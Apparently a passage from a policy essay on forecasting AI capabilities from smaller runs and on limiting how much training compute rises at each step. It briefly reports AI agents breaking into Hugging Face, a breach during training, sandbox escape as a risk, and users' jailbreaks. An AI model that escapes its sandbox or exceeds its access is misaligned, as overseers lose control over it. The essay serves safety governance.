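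Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities that models give to wrong answers, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong answer 5%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer twice the probability. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with scale, as well as that of the right answer.

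### Whether more data points remove the jumps

Many apparent jumps come from studies with only a handful of models spread over several orders of magnitude, where a steep but smooth curve looks like a cliff. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, filled in the gaps with models that other people had already trained. They collected 77 open models from 21 families and their scores on eight standard benchmarks. Three composite scores, which roughly represent general ability, reasoning and programming, captured about 97% of the variation. They then fitted two relationships:

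log-odds of success = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

Sᵢ = θᵢ × log C + νᵢ

The S terms are the composite scores, and the first relationship is the same for all models. In the second, θ and ν vary by model family because some developers get more ability out of each operation than others. Solving for C gives the compute that a reference family (Meta's Llama 2 in the paper) would need to match a given model. This is essentially effective compute, and a developer can estimate it without knowing how the given model was trained.

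Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, and tested them on 30 that had used more. The curves accurately predicted performance on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words, often from models that scored only slightly above chance. For the two arithmetic tasks, the researchers used a lower compute cutoff because too many of the weaker models had already mastered them. Predictions from raw compute were much less accurate. In May 2024, the researchers also published forecasts for future models, which held up well that September on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

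They then tested the method on agents, which take many actions in a row. Using results from weaker models, they accurately predicted GPT-4's overall scores on two collections of agent tasks and Claude 2's on one of them. Programming ability was especially important. These results are encouraging, but one or two models are a small test, and the scores were averages over many tasks. The method also needs the new model's scores on the simple benchmarks. To forecast an agent's performance before training, a developer would first have to forecast those scores from pilot runs, and the errors from both forecasts would combine.

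Even if every ability follows a smooth curve, a developer that scales up in large steps may see a jump. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 8% on three-digit addition, and the version with 13 times as many parameters scored 80%, a 46-fold increase in the odds of a correct answer. The 8% score provided a warning, because without that model OpenAI would have seen scores go from under 1% straight to 80%. Pilot runs can provide such a warning only if at least one is large enough to show the ability beginning.

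### Fine-tuning small models to see further ahead

Snell and colleagues looked for a way to forecast an ability while every available model still scores at chance. They describe the takeoff with a bent line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The score stays flat at B until the loss L falls below E, the point of emergence, and then rises with slope A. Fine-tuning a model on the task moves E to a higher loss, so a weaker model can show the ability. More fine-tuning examples move it further. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted

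E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Here C is a constant, not compute. They then extrapolated down to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt to estimate where an untuned model would first show the ability.

They tested this on four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, using open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Every prediction of the loss at which an ability emerges was within 0.1 of the true value, and many were much closer. In the earlier example with a loss of 2.0, an error of 0.1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.8 in compute. In the best cases, the method worked using only models with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. That range matches the fourfold interval in Anthropic's old policy but is too short for a tenfold step.

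If a small model can do a hazardous task after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, the developer can see the problem without extrapolating to a larger model, because anyone who steals the small model's weights could probably make it do the same. A failure is less informative, because the model may lack the ability or the examples may have been poor. High-quality examples of hazardous work are hard to collect safely.

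### Predicting reinforcement learning

All of these methods grew out of pretraining, where the loss gives a smooth quantity to extrapolate. Reinforcement learning had no comparable law until Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, writes as

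R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

R is the reward, such as the share of problems solved. R₀ is its value before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling it approaches, B controls how fast it rises, and M is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain. Khatri and colleagues extended a training run of an 8-billion-parameter model to 100,000 GPU-hours and found that the reward stayed close to the extrapolated curve. Scores on a mathematics competition not included in the training problems also rose steadily.

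A curve like this is easy to extrapolate once it has begun to flatten, but very hard before then. Suppose that R₀ is zero and B is 1. One recipe has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half that ceiling at 100 units of compute. Another has a ceiling of 100% and reaches half that ceiling at 200 units.

| Compute | Reward with a 50% ceiling | Reward with a 100% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.5% | 0.5% |
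| 10 units | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| 100 units | 25% | 33% |
| 1,000 units | 45% | 83% |

A pilot that stops at 10 units would almost certainly not reveal the difference between the two, which is modest at 100 units and enormous at 1,000.

A short pilot could also make the recipe that ends up most capable look like the weaker one. According to the survey, letting a model write longer answers and using larger batches both raise the ceiling but slow early progress. Larger models do better too. One overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute, so a pilot on a small model doesn't give the ceiling for a large one.

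The largest of these runs was still small by frontier standards. If its chips performed like H100s at 40% of their rated speed, its 100,000 GPU-hours would be about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1/3,000 of the estimated total for Grok 4. The rewards also came from problems that a computer can check. A developer could build a similar reward for hacking exercises and fit the same curve to it, but the result would provide little information about abilities that a computer can't check, such as practical help with laboratory work.

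### OpenAI's held run

In August 2026, OpenAI used smaller runs to decide whether to begin a larger one. After its agents broke into Hugging Face and it found early signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, it said its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations. It wanted to see how the models behaved, check that its safeguards worked and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

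OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement. OpenAI said in its 1 September statement that it had held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra while it raised the safety and security standards for their training environment, and that it restarted this one after the new requirements were in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The statement gives detailed results for Astra but none for the smaller runs. It omits how many there were, how much compute they used and what result would have kept the large run on hold. It attributes the restart to the new requirements and mentions no findings from the smaller runs. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much those runs contributed to the decision to restart.

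The pilots were meant to test behaviour and safeguards, and OpenAI didn't claim that they would forecast the large run's abilities, so their purpose differed from that of the GPT-4 pilots. A small run can reasonably test whether monitors raise alerts and whether staff respond in time, since these depend largely on software and procedures. It is a weaker test of a sandbox, because a more capable model may find a way out that a less capable one missed. It is even weaker evidence of alignment, which can get worse as training continues.

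The internet breach during training that September and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra support this caution, though it is unclear whether either model came from the restarted run. Holding the run was still a real precaution, because OpenAI accepted considerable cost and delay to improve its safeguards before scaling up. If it had also published a forecast for the large run, others could later have compared it with the result.

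### METR's proposal to forecast thresholds in compute

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for developers whose models are still behind the frontier. It defines thresholds as scores on inexpensive tests, such as questions about laboratory protocols, and leaves each developer to fill in the numbers. The developer would fit scaling laws to forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed each threshold. Every three to six months, it would share its scores and forecasts with an outside auditor.

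Once a model exceeded one of these thresholds, stricter rules would apply. Before scaling up a leading model, the developer would have to argue in a written safety case that the next increase would not take the model past a hazardous level without the necessary safeguards. The evidence would include test results, scaling laws and transcripts of the model's work. An outside organisation would have to approve the case, and the developer could not train beyond the approved increase. The developer would also repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months, much as Anthropic used to.

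The draft is especially well suited to developers behind the frontier because, unlike those at the frontier, they can compare their models with stronger ones, many of whose scores are public. The draft lists reference scores for one test of biological protocols, on which GPT-4o got 20%, OpenAI's o1 33% and the average expert 38%. A developer whose model scores below all of these can combine them with its own results, using a method like that of Ruan and colleagues, to estimate how far its model is from reaching them.

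The template doesn't say how accurate a forecast has to be. A simple rule would be

permitted increase = forecast distance to the threshold / forecast error

with both measured as factors of effective compute. If the scaling law puts the threshold eight times above the current model, and past forecasts on that test have been off by up to a factor of 2.5, the developer could scale up by 3.2×. If it has no record of past forecasts, it can't fill in the error, and the safety case has to rest on something else. This would give companies a good reason to start registering predictions early, while mistakes are cheap.

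### What a developer can know before a tenfold run

A developer planning a run ten times larger than its best pilot can predict the pretraining loss very accurately if it keeps the recipe fixed. It can usually also predict average scores across many tests. For a single test, it can expect an error of a few points if the pilots already score above chance, the results vary little between checkpoints, and earlier forecasts on that test were accurate. It can predict reward in reinforcement learning if the pilot has run long enough for the reward curve to start flattening. These conditions could hold for parts of a dangerous task, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw.

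Pilot runs can't reliably predict when a model will first do something that every pilot fails at. Fine-tuning the pilots has made such predictions possible on some ordinary tests, for models trained with up to four times as much compute, but none of these studies tried to forecast a hazardous ability. The evidence on agents is from GPT-4's time, when the tasks were much simpler than those that agents attempted in 2026. Pilots also can't show what a technique invented after the run will add, or how a more capable model will behave when it has more opportunities to cause harm. Nobody forecasts an ability that they haven't thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that the right inputs could make it discuss any topic.

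Pilot runs may be most useful for measuring how large a step in effective compute the full run would be. Suppose a developer trains a pilot with its new recipe at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the pilot performs as well as an older model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The new recipe is then about three times as efficient, so a run with ten times the older model's raw compute would use about thirty times its effective compute. The developer would learn this before starting the run, in time to schedule its first safety tests earlier or plan a smaller run. Since the efficiency gain may change with scale, the developer should compare models at two or more sizes, and do so after the same post-training it plans to give the large model.

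## Raising compute in smaller increments

The most direct way to shorten a compute step is to train the next model with less compute. A developer could promise, for example, that no finished model would have more than four times the effective compute of the last one it had tested and deployed. Each intermediate model would have complete post-training, which a checkpoint lacks, and real users, which neither a checkpoint nor a pilot run has. This approach would require extra training runs and more time.

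### What the extra models cost

If every run uses r times as much compute as the one before, the previous run cost 1/r as much as the latest, the run before that 1/r², and so on. As a share of the latest run, all the earlier runs together cost

1/r + 1/r² + 1/r³ + … = 1 / (r − 1)

| Step | Earlier runs, as a share of the latest | The same, if half of each step comes from better methods | Steps in a hundredfold increase | Finished models along the way |
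|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 11% | 46% | 2 | 1 |
| 4× | 33% | 100% | 3.3 | 3 |
| 2× | 100% | 241% | 6.6 | 6 |

A developer that raises compute tenfold at each step already pays for some earlier models. Based on the second column, switching to fourfold steps would raise its total spending on training runs by 20%, and switching to doublings would raise it by 80%.

The third column applies if the limit is on effective compute. In Anthropic's example of baseline progress, extra compute and better methods contribute equally, so a fourfold increase in effective compute takes only twice as many operations. The runs are then closer together in size, and the earlier ones use more operations relative to the latest. Under this assumption, switching from tenfold steps to doublings would more than double the total number of operations across all runs.

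Most of the compute goes into the last few models. If each model uses twice the raw compute of the one before, the second-largest uses half as much as the largest, and the third-largest a quarter. A developer that took big steps at first and small ones only near the suspected threshold would therefore save little compute, though it would save a lot of time.

Raising compute in smaller increments adds less to total compute than it might seem. Final runs take only a minority of research and development compute at the companies Epoch AI has studied. If they take a quarter, using 80% more compute for them raises the total by 20%. The industry also already trains many models of intermediate size. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch AI data in which the notable models of 2023 together took 2.7 times as much training compute as the largest of them, Google's Gemini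 Ultra. The other models therefore took 1.7 times as much as the largest, which is more than a single developer would use for the earlier runs in a series of doublings of raw compute. But competing companies trained these models, and each company knows far more about its own models than about anyone else's.

A developer can also continue training an existing model instead of starting again. Doubling a model's total training compute this way takes half as much new compute as a fresh run to the same total. But the model keeps its original size, while the best size grows with compute. On the same assumptions as for checkpoints, this mismatch wastes about 4% of the compute after a doubling, 13% after a fourfold increase, a third after a tenfold increase and more than three-quarters after a hundredfold increase. So it makes sense to continue a model through a doubling or two and then start a larger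 one. A continued model may also keep unwanted behaviour from its earlier training.

Companies can also make money from the intermediate models, and they already sell such models regularly. But when compute rises in small steps, each model is the best product for only a few months, and each needs its own tests and safeguards.

Waiting for test results also adds to the cost. If the chips stood idle for two weeks of tests after each of six intermediate models, the developer would lose 84 days of chip time, nearly as much as a 100-day final run uses. The loss would be smaller if the developer used the chips to serve customers or run experiments during the tests, as it could in practice.

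### What users find

Testers have to guess who will misuse a model and how, but once the model is in use, the developer can observe some of this directly. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* relays a Washington Post report that a militant group in northern Yemen turned to Claude for help writing software to guide rockets and missiles. Claude refused many of the group's requests, but not all. After a guided rocket failed in a test, the group went back to Claude for help finding the cause. It didn't succeed in developing the weapons. Testers could have asked Claude about missile guidance in a laboratory, but they would have been much less likely to reproduce a group that builds a rocket, sees it fail and comes back with new questions.

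Users also find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. One goal in Anthropic's 2026 policy is for its own staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. This suggests that outsiders were still finding jailbreaks that the staff missed.

The most useful lessons for the next step are probably about elicitation. Users will try many more prompts and tools than a test team can, and may discover a technique that the developer's tests left out. The developer can then add that technique to its tests of the next model.

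Restrictions on access reduce what a developer can learn from ordinary use of a model. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Such restrictions may well be right for dangerous abilities, but those are the most important abilities to learn about, and ordinary use will reveal the least about them. Anthropic's suspension does show that a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers.

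How much people learn from using a model also depends on how capable it is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive anyone much. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, a developer should save its smallest steps for the range just below the threshold. That approach wouldn't satisfy Yudkowsky, who expects many of the worst problems to appear only beyond that range.

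### How long the lessons take

Some lessons should arrive much sooner than others. Users probably find most jailbreaks within weeks, whereas a weapons project could use a model for months before anyone noticed. Suppose that half of the remaining lessons of a given kind arrive in every period of h months. After t months of use, the developer has learned a share of

1 − 2^(−t/h)

| Time in use | Quick lessons (h = 1 month) | Slow lessons (h = 6 months) |
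|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 27% | 5% |
| 60 days | 74% | 20% |
| 90 days | 87% | 29% |
| 6 months | 98% | 50% |
| 1 year | nearly all | 75% |

Current gaps between model releases are short. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, with at least GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in between, so the average gap was at most 2.3 months. Anthropic had released Fable 5 by July, and a Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол*, says Fable 5.2 followed in November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), although some may be variants of one another rather than successive increases in compute.

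With a gap of 2.3 months, a developer would learn about 80% of the quick lessons before the next release, but only 23% of the slow ones. Both figures are too high for the decision about the next model's size, because the developer has to make it before training starts, when the current model has been in use for less time.

A limit on the step therefore needs a minimum period of use to go with it. If each model can have at most r times the effective compute of the last, and new models come at least m months apart, effective compute can grow by at most r^(12/m) a year:

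| Months between models | 2× limit | 4× limit | 10× limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16× | 256× | 10,000× |
| 4 | 8× | 64× | 1,000× |
| 6 | 4× | 16× | 100× |
| 12 | 2× | 4× | 10× |

If effective compute now grows 10 to 15 times a year, a fourfold limit with six months between models would barely slow the average developer, though it would stop anyone from taking several years' growth in one step. It would slow developers considerably if AI research sped up enough to produce the 81-fold yearly growth in Anthropic's example of doubled progress. A limit of one doubling every four months would hold growth slightly below today's pace. I expect companies would accept the fourfold limit much more readily.

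### Rivals that take larger steps

By July 2026, many people at the leading companies thought AI development might soon have to slow down, but that any company that slowed down alone would lose too much. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. Anthropic gives the same reason for no longer promising to pause on its own.

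How far a developer falls behind depends on the size of its steps. Suppose two developers have equal budgets for training runs. One takes tenfold steps and can spend 90% of its budget on its latest model. The other takes twofold steps and can spend only 50%, so the first developer's latest model gets 1.8 times as much compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the second developer is about three months behind, or nearly five if half of each step comes from better methods. With fourfold steps, it would be only one to two months behind. Any time spent waiting to learn from users would add to the delay.

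Amodei estimates, according to Freedom Bunker, that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The leading American company could therefore probably raise compute in fourfold steps without losing its lead over either group. If it raised compute in doublings, it might lose first place at home, though probably not its lead over China.

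Anthropic's policy makes restraint conditional on such a lead. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It also promises to match its competitors' safety if all of them have strong measures, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. None of these promises limits the size of each increase in training compute, but a limit that applied only while Anthropic had a lead would fit among them. The leader trains models larger than anyone has tried, whereas a follower that raises compute tenfold to a level the leader has already reached can learn from the leader's experience, provided the leader shares it.

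Companies have sometimes slowed down without waiting for their rivals to do the same. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's slower scaling in August 2026 with Meta's acceleration. In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while Google kept releasing models. Amodei called this delay "very substantial", but if compute grows ninefold a year, it grows only 1.3-fold in six weeks. A company that can accept such a delay could probably accept raising compute in fourfold steps.

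Competition with China is the harder political problem. President Trump rejected calls to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*). Amodei agrees that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and wants tighter controls on chips and stronger protection against model theft to preserve the American lead (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). The blogger thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes, and large enough to allow precautions (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

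### Hardware that piles up

Another objection is that chips keep accumulating while a limit restricts the size of training runs. When the limit ends, somebody can use all of them at once and increase training compute by a much larger step than anyone would have taken without the limit. This stock of unused capacity is called a hardware overhang.

The longer a limit on training compute lasts, the larger the extra jump that becomes possible when it ends. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023) called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. If the largest sites grow 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI found for the period since August 2024, a six-month pause would allow an extra jump of about 1.8×, a two-year pause 11×, and a three-year pause 36×. If the limit instead let training runs double in compute every year, the extra jump after three years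 would be only 4.5×.

The objection is strong against a long pause with a fixed end date but much weaker against a permanent limit on the size of each step, because a developer with 36 times the chips it needs still can't train a model more than four times as large as the last. The extra chips would let it train faster, though. A run that used to take 100 days might take 10 on ten times the hardware, so the steps could follow one another very quickly unless the rule also set a minimum period of use for each model.

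The danger returns if a government repeals the limit or a developer ignores it. Using the chips to serve customers doesn't remove the danger, since a company can switch many of them to training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes limits on chip production in its plan for halting dangerous training runs. These limits would keep the overhang smaller, but they would also affect everyone who wants chips for other purposes.

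### Progress without larger runs

A limit on raw compute doesn't limit the gains from better methods. Suppose a developer doubles its raw compute every six months. By the yearly figures Anthropic used in 2024, better algorithms would multiply effective compute by 1.7 in that time, and improvements after training would multiply it by another 1.7. Effective compute would then grow almost sixfold at each step. The problem would get worse if AI did more of the research. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* argues that abundant AI labour could greatly speed up progress through post-training improvements, even without massively more compute for experiments.

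One response is to limit effective compute, using pilot runs to estimate how much a new training recipe adds. Regulators could also update a limit on raw compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting it whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best. Both methods work better for improvements made before or during training than for those that users discover later.

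Amodei's November essay focuses on the research loop in which AI models help develop future models. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before letting it work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

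A 90-day wait would limit this loop to about four generations a year, but it would not limit how much effective compute grows in each generation. If each generation increased effective compute tenfold, four generations would multiply it by 10,000. If each increase were limited to twofold, four generations would multiply it by at most 16. The wait gives people time to study a model, and the step limit keeps the next model similar enough that what they learn still applies.

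### Proposals that limit the speed or the step

Kumar and Manning study "frontier-connected" thresholds, which move with the largest model trained so far. For instance, a regulator could impose extra reporting duties for three months on any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model at the start of that period. They consider bands of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, or factors of about 3.2, 10 and 32.

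A threshold that covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would be easier to administer than a fixed one. In one median forecast, it captures a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, while the total above 10²⁵ FLOP grows from 23 at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028. But the duties don't limit how much compute can increase at once, so a developer could train a model with a hundred times the record compute and would only have to report it.

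A large step by one developer could even relax the duties on others. Before Grok-3, the largest model was Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the tenfold band began at 5 × 10²⁴. Grok-3 would have raised the bottom of the band to 4.6 × 10²⁵, and a new model trained with as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have fallen below it, despite being just as dangerous as before. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the merits of such thresholds depend on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

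The pause proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues instead sets an absolute ceiling, enforced partly by tamper-proof limits in the chips. An expert panel would revise it regularly. If the panel doubled the ceiling each time and waited between increases, this would amount to a step limit for the whole field, but the proposal doesn't specify a factor.

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026. It states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them, but it takes no position on when or how much to slow progress. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. It also doesn't ask anyone to change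 the pace now, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Amodei's September essay proposes first embedding outside evaluators in each company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and finally having governments coordinate globally. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that Amodei also raised a possible speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. His November proposals would add a requirement that companies meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further (Common Dreams (2026), *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

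| Proposal | What it would do | Limit on the step |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Stop training above GPT-4's level for at least six months | No growth, temporarily |
| Kumar and Manning, 2025 | Attach duties to models near or above the largest | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | Set an absolute compute ceiling | Only if the panel raises it gradually |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Develop tools for controlling the pace | None |
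| Amodei, September 2026 | Limit the rate of progress | None stated |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Require a wait and safety thresholds | Conditions on advancing, no factor |

The standard that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023, Anthropic's 2024 policy and METR's template for developers behind the frontier all come closer to limiting the size of each step, though none sets a single factor for every developer. Business Today reports that OpenAI prepares safety cases before certain reinforcement-learning runs that it expects to increase a model's capabilities significantly, so these safety cases also depend partly on the expected step.

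Any such rule has to specify whose last model counts. If it is the developer's own, a newcomer starting at 10²⁵ FLOP would need six doublings to pass Grok 4, while established companies continued from their current level. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, already objects that Amodei's plan lets incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. If the rule counts the largest model anyone has trained, one reckless developer can raise the limit for everybody. The rule would avoid both problems if it counted the largest model whose developer has tested it, used it and shared the findings, but companies would have to disclose more than they do now.

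Grok-3 took about 15 times as much raw compute as Grok-2. Under a fourfold limit, xAI would have had to train one more model in between. That model would have used about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost about a quarter as much as Grok-3. If better methods are also counted, the increase was 22- to 27-fold, and xAI would have had to train two models in between.
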